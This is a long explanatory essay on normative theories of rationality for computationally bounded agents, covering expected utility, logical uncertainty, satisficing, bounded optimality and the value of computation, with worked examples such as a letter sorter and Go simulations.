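# Principled models of computationally bounded agents, and whether heuristic systems reach advanced AI first

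## Why limited agents need a standard of their own

Decision theory studies what it means to choose well. Under its standard ideal, called perfect rationality, an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its evidence, and finds that action instantly and without using any resources. People, animals and computer programs fall short of this ideal because they are computationally bounded agents, which have limited time, memory or processing power and use it up by thinking. Since the 1950s, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to work out what counts as good reasoning and action for such agents. Some AI researchers now think that safe AI may depend on the answer.

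The theories they have produced are mostly repairs to the classical one, so the classical one has to come first.

### Expected utility and Bayesian updating

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a convenient small example. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

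EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it.

Expected utility depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the three outcomes had utilities of 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4. The usual justification for putting numbers on outcomes is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet three conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. First, the preferences must form a complete and consistent ordering. Second, any gamble that ranks between a better and a worse one must be exactly as good as some mixture of those two. Third, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble,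 in the same proportion, must not reverse their order.

Bayesian updating is the rule for changing the probabilities when evidence comes in. Suppose the walker owns a barometer that falls before 80% of wet days and 30% of dry ones, and this morning it is steady. The walker multiplies the prior probability of each kind of weather by the probability of a steady barometer in that weather, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for rain and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for no rain. Dividing 0.12 by the total, 0.40, gives a 0.3 chance of rain, down from 0.6. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 7, so the walker should go without it.

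### The missing cost

Those sums take a few seconds, which the formula ignores. This does no harm when there are only two acts and two kinds of weather. But a walker who considered every route, every hour's weather and every possible use of the afternoon would still be calculating when the rain began. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian concluded that no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action requires computation and computation takes time.

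The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory, saw the difficulty in 1967. In his example, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not show it.

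Subtracting a penalty for thinking time from the utilities is not enough to fix the theory, as the bet on π shows. To decide whether computing the digit is worth the penalty, the bettor must be uncertain what the digit is, and the theory does not allow that kind of uncertainty.

### Logical omniscience

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the point with a box that has one chute at the top where a ball goes in and two chutes where it may come out. Inside is an elaborate contraption of ramps, levers and trapdoors. Someone who doesn't know which contraption is inside can be unsure where the ball will come out. Probability theory handles this case well, because the person can assign probabilities to the possible contraptions and update them after watching a few balls.

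Now suppose the same person has the complete blueprint. The blueprint determines where the ball will go, but the mechanism is so intricate that nobody has had time to trace the path. An ordinary person would still be unsure and would accept a bet at suitable odds. Under the axioms of probability, however, if one statement entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. So if the blueprint entails that the ball will take the left chute, anyone certain of the blueprint must already be certain that it will. The assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes is called logical omniscience.

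Bayesian updating doesn't help here either, because it is a rule for learning from observations. A person who traces three more levers in the blueprint has observed nothing new, yet it is plainly reasonable for their confidence to change. This is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not computed. Soares and Fallenstein hold that almost all practical reasoning involves some of it, since working out what a plan will lead to, or what software will do, requires drawing new consequences from what one already knows.

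The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a way round the problem in 1983. He imagined an accomplice who knows the answer and reveals only part of what he knows, so that one can be coherently unsure about the accomplice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this replaces the original doubt, about the digit or the ball, with doubt about somebody's testimony. Several theories assign probabilities directly to facts that nobody has yet computed, and they need their own section.

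### Three things to ask of a chess player

Chess has no chance or hidden information, so all the difficulty in it comes from limited computation. That makes it a good example for distinguishing three things that "playing well" can mean.

Chess has a precise definition of a best move, but the definition does not help anyone find one. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explains that in every position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. A best move is one that leads to the most favourable of these classes that the player can reach.

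There is also a procedure that would find it, which is to list every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends, then work backwards, choosing the best option for each side at every step. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, and that a game lasts 40 moves a side. That makes 10¹²⁰ lines of play. At one line per microsecond, he wrote, the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years, though his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶. Russell and Subramanian call a system like this "calculatively rational", meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate.

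Shannon sketched a program that plays a decent game of chess before its clock runs out. It cannot search to the end of the game, so it looks a few moves ahead and uses a formula to score the positions it reaches. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each available legal move adds a tenth. A side that is a rook up, with two more weak pawns than its opponent and ten fewer legal moves, scores 5 − 1 − 1 = +3. The program then assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. If its three possible moves lead, after the worst reply to each, to scores of +1, −7 and −6, it plays the first.

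One could accept all this and still keep perfect rationality as the only standard. A child's wrong answer to a long sum is still wrong, even if the sum was too hard for the child. The encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality similarly points out that the axioms of arithmetic determine which answers are correct, though they are no use for teaching arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists take the opposite view. They have concluded that complete consistency is the wrong norm for humans because no human could check all of their beliefs for consistency.

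Someone choosing between two chess programs for a given computer and clock knows that neither plays perfectly, but needs to know which will do better. The definition of the best move cannot settle this alone, because the answer also depends on the machine and the time allowed. Russell and Subramanian keep expected utility as the measure of success but apply it to whole programs instead of single actions because, they argue, designers control programs. They call the resulting property bounded optimality. A limited agent can therefore have its own standard without a new account of what is valuable.

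### Simon and satisficing

Herbert Simon, an economist and later a pioneer of AI, gave the subject its name when he introduced the phrase "bounded rationality" in 1957. Two years earlier, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he had criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, can rank all the outcomes and can calculate which option leads to the best one. Simon found no evidence that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a kind of rationality that fitted the information and computing power organisms actually have.

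Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, in which an agent sets a threshold for what counts as good enough (the "aspiration level"), examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. The aspiration level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are not, which makes the search likely to end. In chess, a satisficing player stops searching after finding a good move. Simon tried a version of this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side would allow about 10²⁴ lines of play, but he needed to examine fewer than 100. Two positions are a small sample, but the saving is large enough to be convincing.

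Simon's other example is the sale of a house, in which offers arrive in sequence and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can sometimes calculate the lowest offer worth accepting. Suppose one offer comes on each of three days, each is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must take the last. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. A seller who reaches the second day therefore has an even chance of accepting an offer that averages $17,500 and an even chance of falling back on $15,000. The average of the two, $16,250, is the right threshold for the first day. Simon argued that this calculation requires nearly complete knowledge of the offers to come. A real seller starts with a high threshold and adjusts it as offers arrive, without computing probabilities.

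Russell and Subramanian thought satisficing was a useful description of real decision-makers but had never become a general method for designing agents. One could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed. Simon had partly anticipated this criticism in 1955, when he argued that an organism does not generally know how much effort its own search will take, so it may be unable to weigh that effort against the benefits. The more mathematical theories since then have mostly used optimisation, and Simon's objection applies whenever one of them requires a quantity that the agent cannot easily estimate.

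### Principled models and heuristic systems

The calculated threshold and the adjusted one may lead to the same sale at the same price, but they differ in whether anyone can explain why the rule is right. A principled model includes a definition of success and a derivation of the rule from that definition. A heuristic system is one that people adopt because it works in tests, without a theory of why it works or when it will fail.

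Soares and Fallenstein offer a usable criterion for understanding a system formally, which is to know exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why this particular system should be expected to solve it. They contrast this with a circuit that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved in 2002. The search program was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It arrived at a circuit that used the tracks of its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This circuit passed its test, but presumably it would have stopped working with no computers nearby, and no one could have learned that from the test.

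Most real systems combine principled and heuristic parts, as Shannon's chess program does. Its rule of assuming the opponent's best reply follows from the definition of the game, and the program would play perfectly if its scoring formula were exact. But the formula is inexact. Shannon described the maxims behind it as generalisations from many games with only a "statistical validity", and some of its coefficients were his own rough guesses. He did have a small piece of theory about where it fails. In the middle of an exchange of queens, the side that has just captured appears to be a queen ahead, so the formula is meaningful only in quiet positions. "Heuristic" in this sense describes what people know about a system, so a proof could make the same program less heuristic without changing its code.

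### Two claims about AI

Soares and Fallenstein wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose programme of highly reliable agent design sought a complete formal description of good reasoning and decision-making. They argued for starting this work early because, although the foundations might emerge "during the normal course of AI research", powerful systems might come long before the tools needed to use them safely. In 2014 both were possibilities about a distant technology. Stated more strongly, they become two claims that evidence can support or undermine. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work.

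The claim of incidental solution is that researchers building advanced AI will work out the theory of bounded agents along the way, so studying it separately adds little.

One claim is that heuristic systems will arrive first, meaning that advanced AI will come from methods that work in tests but that nobody properly understands. A second is that this makes a principled theory more valuable, because safer designs would depend on it. Both claims can be true, since the theory could still emerge as a by-product after the systems it was meant to make safe.

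## Bounded optimality, or the best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality as a foundation for AI. They compared it with perfect rationality, calculative rationality and metalevel rationality, in which an agent also chooses the best way to think. The four standards can require quite different behaviour on the same machine.

### Four standards for a letter sorter

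The paper's running example is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. Suppose that a correctly sorted letter earns 100 points, that each second spent on it costs 5, and that half the letters are typed and half handwritten. The machine has three ways of reading them. (The figures are illustrative, not the paper's.)

| Reader | Time per letter | Typed letters correct | Handwritten letters correct | Average score after time costs |
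|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 90% | 30% | 50 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 90% | 90% | 55 |
| Exhaustive | 60 seconds | 95% | 95% | −205 |

A perfectly rational sorter would put each letter in the most probable bin the moment it arrived. If the exhaustive reader always finds that bin, the perfect sorter would average 95 points. No program can do this, because finding the bin takes a minute. A calculatively rational sorter takes that minute, so it gets the same 95 points but loses 300 points for the time.

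Under metalevel rationality, which Good called "type II" rationality in 1971, the agent makes each decision by carrying out whichever computation gives the best result after subtracting a penalty for the time it takes. Here the agent would use the quick reader on typed letters, scoring 80 points, and the slow reader on handwritten ones, scoring 55, for an average of 67.5. But it must first find out which kind of letter it has. If that takes 4 seconds, the average drops to 47.5, which is worse than using the slow reader on everything. Russell and Subramanian objected that choosing the best computation also takes time and is often harder than solving the original problem.

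A bounded-optimal sorter runs whichever program has the best average after counting all the time the program takes. If the only candidates are the three readers and a program that inspects each letter first, the slow reader is best, with an average of 55. If inspection took 1 second instead of 4, the program that inspects first would average 62.5 and be bounded-optimal. A bounded-optimal program can therefore include metareasoning (choosing computations one at a time, the subject of the next section) when the benefit outweighs the time it takes.

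### The definition

The formal version separates an agent's behaviour from the program that produces it. An agent function f gives an action for every possible history of percepts (the agent's inputs). At each time step, a machine M running a program l takes the latest percept and the program's internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action, which may be to do nothing if the program is still computing. Every program running on M therefore produces some agent function, which includes any delays caused by computation.

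The reverse is not true, since there are many agent functions that no program on M can produce. Russell and Subramanian call a function "feasible" on M if some program on M produces it. This is stricter than computability, which only requires that some program eventually gives the right output, because the program must run on M and give the output at the right time.

The utility function U assigns a number to each complete history of the environment. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. Running l on M in an environment E produces a history, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of that history. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face uses a class of environments **E**, gives each member a probability p(E), and takes the average:

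V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

A perfectly rational agent has the agent function f that makes V(f, **E**) as large as possible, out of all agent functions. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and "argmax" means the member of the set with the highest value. The two definitions use the same utility and the same environments, and differ only in what they allow the designer to choose from.

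In tournament chess, a program that searched to the end of the game would choose perfect moves if it had enough time, but it would not be a perfectly rational player, because it would run out of time and lose before it finished searching.

### Why choose programs, and why a best one exists

For a single decision in a known situation, the best program is trivial. In one particular chess position, a program that prints the winning move without any search beats every program that has to look for it. A program needs to work out its answer only when it must handle many positions and its designer doesn't know which will come up. A shortcut that is occasionally wrong may then be sensible. It is hard to justify such a shortcut one decision at a time, because whenever it fails, some other computation would have done better.

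Russell (2017) made the stronger claim in *Defining Intelligence* that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because there is no answer to the question of what to do when one cannot calculate what to do. One can only ask which configuration would do best on average. This seems too strong, since sending a letter to a bin known to be wrong is irrational by any standard in the letter sorter example. But he is right that a single poor choice does not show that the program behind it is poor.

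He also said that he had wanted a definition that was certain to have a solution. A machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must have the highest value. This proves that a best program exists but doesn't show how to find it. Russell and Subramanian considered a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory and could not yet say which program was best for it. Eight megabytes is 2²⁶ bits, so the number of possible programs is 2 raised to the power 2²⁶, which has about 20 million digits.

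Game theorists had already found that the outcome of a game can change when players choose programs instead of individual moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If two unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray every time. But if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. Abraham Neyman stated this result in 1985, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved it in 1994. Russell and Subramanian regard it as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

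### Fixed and uncertain deadlines

To prove that a particular agent was bounded-optimal, Russell and Subramanian needed a machine simple enough to analyse. Their machine has a set of decision procedures, each with a known running time t and quality q, the expected reward from following its recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine follows the recommendation of the completed procedure with the highest q.

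With a fixed deadline, the best program is a single procedure, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. With a fixed penalty c per second, it is again a single procedure, the one with the largest q − ct, which is how the slow reader beat the quick and exhaustive ones.

Uncertain deadlines are more interesting. Suppose the next letter may arrive at any moment, and a signal tells the machine when it does, so that the machine can act at once on its best answer so far. It now makes sense to get a rough answer first, in case there is no time for a better one. If the list runs from lower to higher quality, each procedure adds its improvement on the one before, multiplied by the chance that it finishes before the deadline:

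V = Σ (qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁) × P(the deadline comes after procedure i finishes)

In the paper's example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in a 10-second period. Running the first procedure and then the second has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25. Adding the third makes no difference, because it would finish at 14 seconds, after the deadline. Running the second procedure alone also gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence does better. If the first procedure had a quality of 0.3, running it and then the second would have an expected value of 0.30, more than any other sequence.

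With more procedures, finding the best list is itself a computational problem. At least one optimal list always runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, so only lists in that order need to be considered. There are still 2ⁿ of them for n procedures, or about a trillion when n is 40. The paper uses dynamic programming to build a table of the best value of any list that ends with a given procedure at a given time, which avoids evaluating the same beginning twice. The number of steps grows in proportion to n²L, where L is the total running time of all the procedures. For 40 procedures that take from 1 to 40 seconds, that is about 1.3 million steps.

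Russell and Subramanian then simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from. They assumed that accuracy rises with running time, from 59% for a network that takes one second to 99% for one that takes five. Letters arrived at random, and the average gap between them varied from run to run. The optimal list and the best single network both performed best at around six letters a minute, where the list outperformed the single network by about 7% on the same hardware.

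They also tried two rules of thumb, which chose the network that would finish in time for 50% or 90% of letters. The 50% rule matched the best single network when the gaps averaged 2 seconds or less, but did far worse when they averaged more than 5 seconds. The 90% rule did badly with average gaps of up to 3 seconds and caught up above 4 seconds. They then made arrivals less regular while keeping the average gap at 20 seconds. This hardly affected the optimal list, and its lead over the best single network grew.

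A seven per cent gain is useful for a machine that already exists. But Russell and Subramanian assumed the accuracy curve rather than measuring it, and in their model a network's accuracy depends only on its running time, not on how hard the letter is to read.

### Ignoring constant factors

Exact optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster machine or a different deadline may change which program is best. Computer scientists who study algorithms have a similar problem, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors. Two sorting methods count as equally efficient if neither ever takes more than, say, three times as long as the other. Russell and Subramanian did the same for agents. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

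V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster, and V\* is the lowest value that the program gets in any environment of complexity n. In the worst case, l is as good as any other program if its machine is faster by some fixed factor. The factor applies to the machine because these programs control when they stop, so allowing them more time would not have the same effect. The usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case.

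The definition provides only an asymptotic guarantee, so it does not cover environments simpler than n₀, which could include every environment that anyone cares about. The constant k could also be too large to be useful, as Russell and Subramanian acknowledge.

### The doubling construction

The constant is small for one important problem. Suppose the designer knows the best program for any fixed deadline but not what the deadline will be. The solution, which Russell had developed earlier with Shlomo Zilberstein, is to run the best program for a deadline of 1 unit of time, then the best for 2 units, then 4, 8 and so on. Each run starts from scratch, and the machine keeps the best answer found so far.

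A rival program designed for a known deadline of 5 seconds can use all 5. The doubling program's 8-second run gives an answer at least as good, because the best program for 8 seconds cannot be worse than the best for 5. That run ends after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times faster, so the answer is ready before the deadline.

The same argument works for any deadline t of at least one unit. Let 2ʲ be the first power of 2 that is at least t. It is less than 2t, or the previous power would have been large enough. The runs up to and including the one of length 2ʲ take 1 + 2 + … + 2ʲ = 2ʲ⁺¹ − 1 units, which is less than twice 2ʲ and so less than 4t. One factor of 2 comes from rounding the deadline up, and the other from the time spent on earlier runs. If each run were b times as long as the last, the same reasoning would give a factor of b²/(b − 1), which is smallest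 when b is 2. Tripling the length each time, or increasing it by half, would give 4.5 instead of 4.

In the example with three procedures, the doubling program does nothing in the 1-second run, uses the first procedure in the 2-second and 4-second runs, and uses the third in the 8-second run. On the original machine, the third procedure would finish after 11 seconds, too late to be useful, and the program would be worth only 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the optimal list. On a machine four times faster, the third procedure finishes after 2.75 seconds and the program is worth about 0.55. The result therefore depends on the speed-up, though in this example a machine twice as fast would be enough to beat the optimal list.

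A program built this way is universal, meaning that it is asymptotically bounded optimal however the value of an answer depends on time. It still needs a stopping rule. If a signal announces the deadline, the program stops then. If every second of delay lowers the answer's value, the designer must specify the quality at which to stop, which is the quality that the best program for that rate of loss would reach. This is Simon's aspiration level again, now with a derivation, but the designer must know how well the best program would do to set it.

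Russell and Subramanian hoped to use universal programs as components of larger systems. The main difficulty is dividing the available time among the components. Zilberstein and Russell showed that computing this division takes only linear time when the components form a tree with a limited number of branches at each point. The result is encouraging, but it assumes that someone has already chosen the components and how they fit together.

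### Which problems will the agent face?

All of these results take the class of environments as given. If the post office in the first example stopped handling handwritten letters, the quick reader would average 80 points and the slow one 55. The machine would then be running the wrong program, even though nothing inside it had changed. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, accepts bounded optimality as the right goal for designing agents but sees a serious gap here, since it isn't obvious how to decide which problems to expect. He proposes judging an agent by the problems it would face if deployed, and making tests as realistic as possible. This is sensible engineering advice, but it gives no guarantee about problems the tests leave out.

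Russell and Subramanian offer a partial mathematical answer, which is to learn from a sample of problems. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the estimate of its quality is off by at most ε_q, the resulting program is within ε + 2ε_q of the optimum. For example, if the procedures are within 2 percentage points of the best and the estimates are off by at most 1, the loss is at most 4 points. The result holds with high probability when future problems come from the same source as the sample, and the number of examples required is manageable for some kinds of procedure. An agent that learns or acts in the world may change the problems it meets later, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that little was known about that case.

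The worst-case definition of asymptotic bounded optimality needs no probabilities, but someone still has to specify the class of environments. One could instead require good performance in every computable environment, as theories of universal agents do.

Simple rules often depend on unstated assumptions about the environment. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein found that a satisficing procedure matched or beat more sophisticated statistical methods in a simulated contest. Das argues that a simple rule can win such a contest only if it is a better method of inference or has better information about the environment built into it. In the second case, it could lose its advantage in a different environment.

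The freedom to choose the environment also makes it easy to call things optimal after the fact. In *Humans*, Tom Griffiths describes a related approach to human thought called resource rationality, which asks how an agent with limited cognitive resources should act. According to Russell, many researchers now reinterpret apparent human irrationality as bounded optimality, and people's so-called mistakes can be shown to be boundedly optimal "if you make enough assumptions". Without limits on the assumptions, one could show the same of any program by choosing a utility function that rewards exactly what the program does. The claim is informative only if researchers fix the machine, the environments and the utility function beforehand, preferably on independent evidence.

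Perfect rationality also needs prior probabilities, so it has a version of the same problem. But for an agent meant to work in the world at large, nobody can specify the environment class in enough detail to prove a theorem about it. This is probably the most serious limitation of bounded optimality as a theory for advanced AI.

### The designer is bounded too

Finding the best program may be much harder than the task the program performs. Das describes an agent that must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and learns after each whether it was right. Even if its computing resources are specified exactly, none of the several standard learning methods is clearly the best across different domains. Finding the best program for the mail sorter is also difficult. John Binder showed in 1994 that an algorithm that can only look up the probability of the deadline one moment at a time needs an exponential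 number of look-ups in the worst case. Dynamic programming avoids this when the total running time is small, and efficient methods exist that get close to the optimum.

The best reply is that designers do this computation once, while an agent that reasoned about its own reasoning would do it at every decision. At six letters a minute, a sorter handles over three million letters a year, so a week of computation to improve its program adds little per letter. Designers also don't need to consider every possible program. In *Bounded optimality*, a short statement on the website of the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who was using the term by 1987, designers identify which features of the hardware and software they can adjust and which are fixed.

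Das finds this division of labour reasonable but observes that it only moves the burden from the agent to the designer. That seems right, since the designer also has limited time and the definition doesn't say when to stop looking for a better program. The definition can still be used to compare two existing programs, and the designer should use whichever does better on the same machine and the same expected problems. Das recommends using the best program known, which is a more modest goal than finding the best possible.

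### What the agent itself learns from it

Another objection to bounded optimality is that it helps designers decide what to build without helping agents decide how to think. A person who has ten minutes to make a decision can't act on the advice to be running the best program for a human brain. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* in effect accepts this, arguing that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and a designer. This is a good reply for artificial agents, because their designers can build the conclusions into them. The mail sorter, for example, can run its procedures in the right order without a theory of rationality. The reply is weaker for people, and for any agent that has to revise its own methods, because such an agent is partly its own designer.

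The definition also doesn't specify the internal structure of the best program. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating", and they expected learning to play a large part in discovering optimal designs. A search over programs could therefore find the optimal one without anyone being able to prove that it was optimal or explain how it worked, in which case it would still be a heuristic system to the people using it.

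## Counting the cost of thinking

Bounded optimality assesses a whole program from the outside, so the program itself need not account for the computation it uses. Other theories treat that computation as a factor in the decision. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a game in which it clearly matters. A player sees a random odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. Most people would do that for a small number and take the dollar for a very large one, since the computing power would cost more than the extra dollar.

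### The value of a computation

Metareasoning treats each computation as an action that uses time or other resources and may improve the agent's decision. Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which is worth 5, and action B, which is worth either 10 or −2 with equal chance. B is worth 4 on average, so without further thinking the agent should take A.

Suppose a computation would reveal what B is worth. Half the time the answer is 10, and the agent takes B. The other half it is −2, and the agent takes A and gets 5. The average is 7.5, which is 2.5 more than the agent would get without thinking, so the computation is worth doing if it costs less than 2.5. If it costs 1, the value of computation is 1.5.

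Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the general definition in the early 1990s. As *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) presents it, the value of a computation c, for an agent with beliefs b, is

VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision from doing c and then continuing optimally − cost of c

The agent does whichever computation has the highest value. When none has a positive value, it stops and takes the action that currently looks best. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) uses nearly the same quantity, the gain in utility minus the cost of the extra computation. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) had suggested using knowledge of how quickly a method's answers improve as it runs to estimate this gain.

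A computation is valuable only if it might change the choice. If B were worth either 4.5 or 3.5, the agent would take A in both cases, so finding out which would be worth nothing. An unreliable computation can still help. Suppose its result is right about B 80% of the time. After a favourable result, B is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 on average, so the agent takes it. After an unfavourable result, the agent takes A. The agent then gets 6.3 on average, which is 1.3 more than it would get without the computation. If the result were right less than about 58% of the time, the agent would take A whatever the result was, so the computation would be worthless.

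I. J. Good proposed using this idea to control chess search in 1968, and Russell and Wefald tried it on the board game Othello. Hay, Russell and colleagues applied it to Go in *Selecting Computations* (2012). Go programs of the time simulated many games from each candidate move and chose which move to simulate next with a formula designed for slot machines. The formula steers away from options that look poor, because a gambler loses money on every pull of a bad machine. A simulated loss takes only time, so a program should be more willing to test a doubtful move, provided the result might change its choice. The formula also has no rule for when to stop simulating.

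Hay and colleagues modified a strong Go program so that it chose its simulations at the first move by their estimated value, stopped when that value fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified version won 64% of its games against the original. The quantity to estimate came from the theory, but they set the threshold by trying several and keeping the one that won the most games.

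### Deciding how to decide

The numbers in the example with A and B were given, but a real agent must estimate what a computation will be worth, and estimating takes time too. Suppose the computation takes time worth 1. An agent that simply does it averages 6.5. An agent that first uses time worth 2 to work out whether the computation is worth doing averages 4.5, less than the 5 it could have had by taking A immediately. It could try to decide whether to make the estimate, but that decision would also take time, and so on without end. Lin, in *On the Regress Problem of Deciding How to Decide*, points out that people do stop this regress at some point in daily life, and that the problem is to explain what makes stopping rational.

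Metareasoning can take a lot of computation. Conitzer and Sandholm studied an agent with several problems to solve and a method for each that gives better answers the longer it runs (*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, 2003). Dividing the agent's time among the problems is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The letter sorter could lose more by inspecting each letter than it gained. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect metareasoning would probably do worse than none in many settings, though a limited amount may do better than either.

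The economist Barton Lipman addressed the regress directly in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). In his example, an agent can have $100 or a sum that depends on whether a particular 500-digit number is prime. The rules determine the sum, but the agent doesn't know what it is. The agent could also try to calculate the answer, use an approximation or buy a book of algorithms. It may be unsure how well any of these would work, so its options must also include ways to find out, then ways to find out how well those work, and so on.

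Lipman proved that the list eventually stops changing if the modeller keeps extending it for long enough, possibly beyond infinitely many steps. It then contains every option for resolving uncertainty about the options on it, so the modeller can assume that the agent picks whichever looks best without leaving out a further level.

This shows that an economist can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the best procedure, but it is much less help to someone building such an agent. The agent in the model never works through the levels. It acts on how the options look to it, and Lipman allows those perceptions to be completely wrong. A designer still has to decide what perceptions the agent should start with and how much effort it should put into improving them.

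Bounded optimality offers one practical solution. The designer finds in advance a good rule for allocating computation, much as developers now train language models to decide how long to reason.

### When looking one step ahead fails

The usual shortcut is the myopic approximation, in which the agent assumes the next computation will be its last. It then only has to compare deciding now with deciding after one more step, and the computation this takes is often small enough for the designer to ignore. According to *Learning to Select Computations* (2017), the approximation gives the best policy when each computation brings a smaller improvement than the one before. But an agent using it will think too little if several computations are useful only in combination. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) uses a similar assumption and acknowledges that it overlooks later opportunities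 to improve the plan.

Hay and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must choose between two moves. The safe move wins half the time. The uncertain move wins either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain move any number of times before choosing. Suppose a win adds 1 to the agent's score and each simulation subtracts 0.001.

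The first simulation is worthwhile. If it succeeds, the estimated chance of winning with the doubtful move rises from 1/2 to 5/9, so the agent now prefers it to the safe move. A second success would raise the estimate to 3/5 and leave the preference unchanged. A failure would return the estimate to 1/2, the same as the safe move, so switching would gain nothing. No single further simulation can improve the choice, so a myopic agent stops.

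Two failures in a row, however, would lower the estimate to 4/9 and make the safe move better. Running two more simulations raises the expected chance of winning by 1/81, or about 0.012, which is more than the 0.002 deducted for running them. The myopic agent misses this gain because it never considers two simulations together.

Stopping too early loses much of the benefit of simulating. An agent that stops after one simulation raises its probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.528. One that continues until the successes and failures differ by five runs about 14 simulations on average and wins with probability 0.578, for a net value of 0.564 after subtracting the penalty for simulating.

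Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy always continues computing when the myopic one does, so a myopic agent can stop too early but never too late. They also proved that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost per computation. Perfect information about the doubtful move would be worth 1/12, so the limit here is an average of about 83 simulations.

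That limit applies only to the average. Successes and failures can keep cancelling out, so the agent remains as uncertain as when it started and has just as much reason to continue. On an unlucky run, even the best policy may compute for longer than the decision was worth.

A better approximation looks any number of steps ahead, but only at computations about one action at a time. This solves the example exactly, because only one of the moves is uncertain. Hay and colleagues tested it on simulated problems with 25 uncertain actions, where it clearly beat the myopic policy and the other methods they tried. The approximation assumes that a computation about one action reveals nothing about the others. This is often untrue in planning, because different plans share steps.

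### Paying for information

Metareasoning requires a list of possible computations and a penalty for each. Information-cost models don't need the list. They penalize the agent according to how far its deliberation moves it from what it would have done by default.

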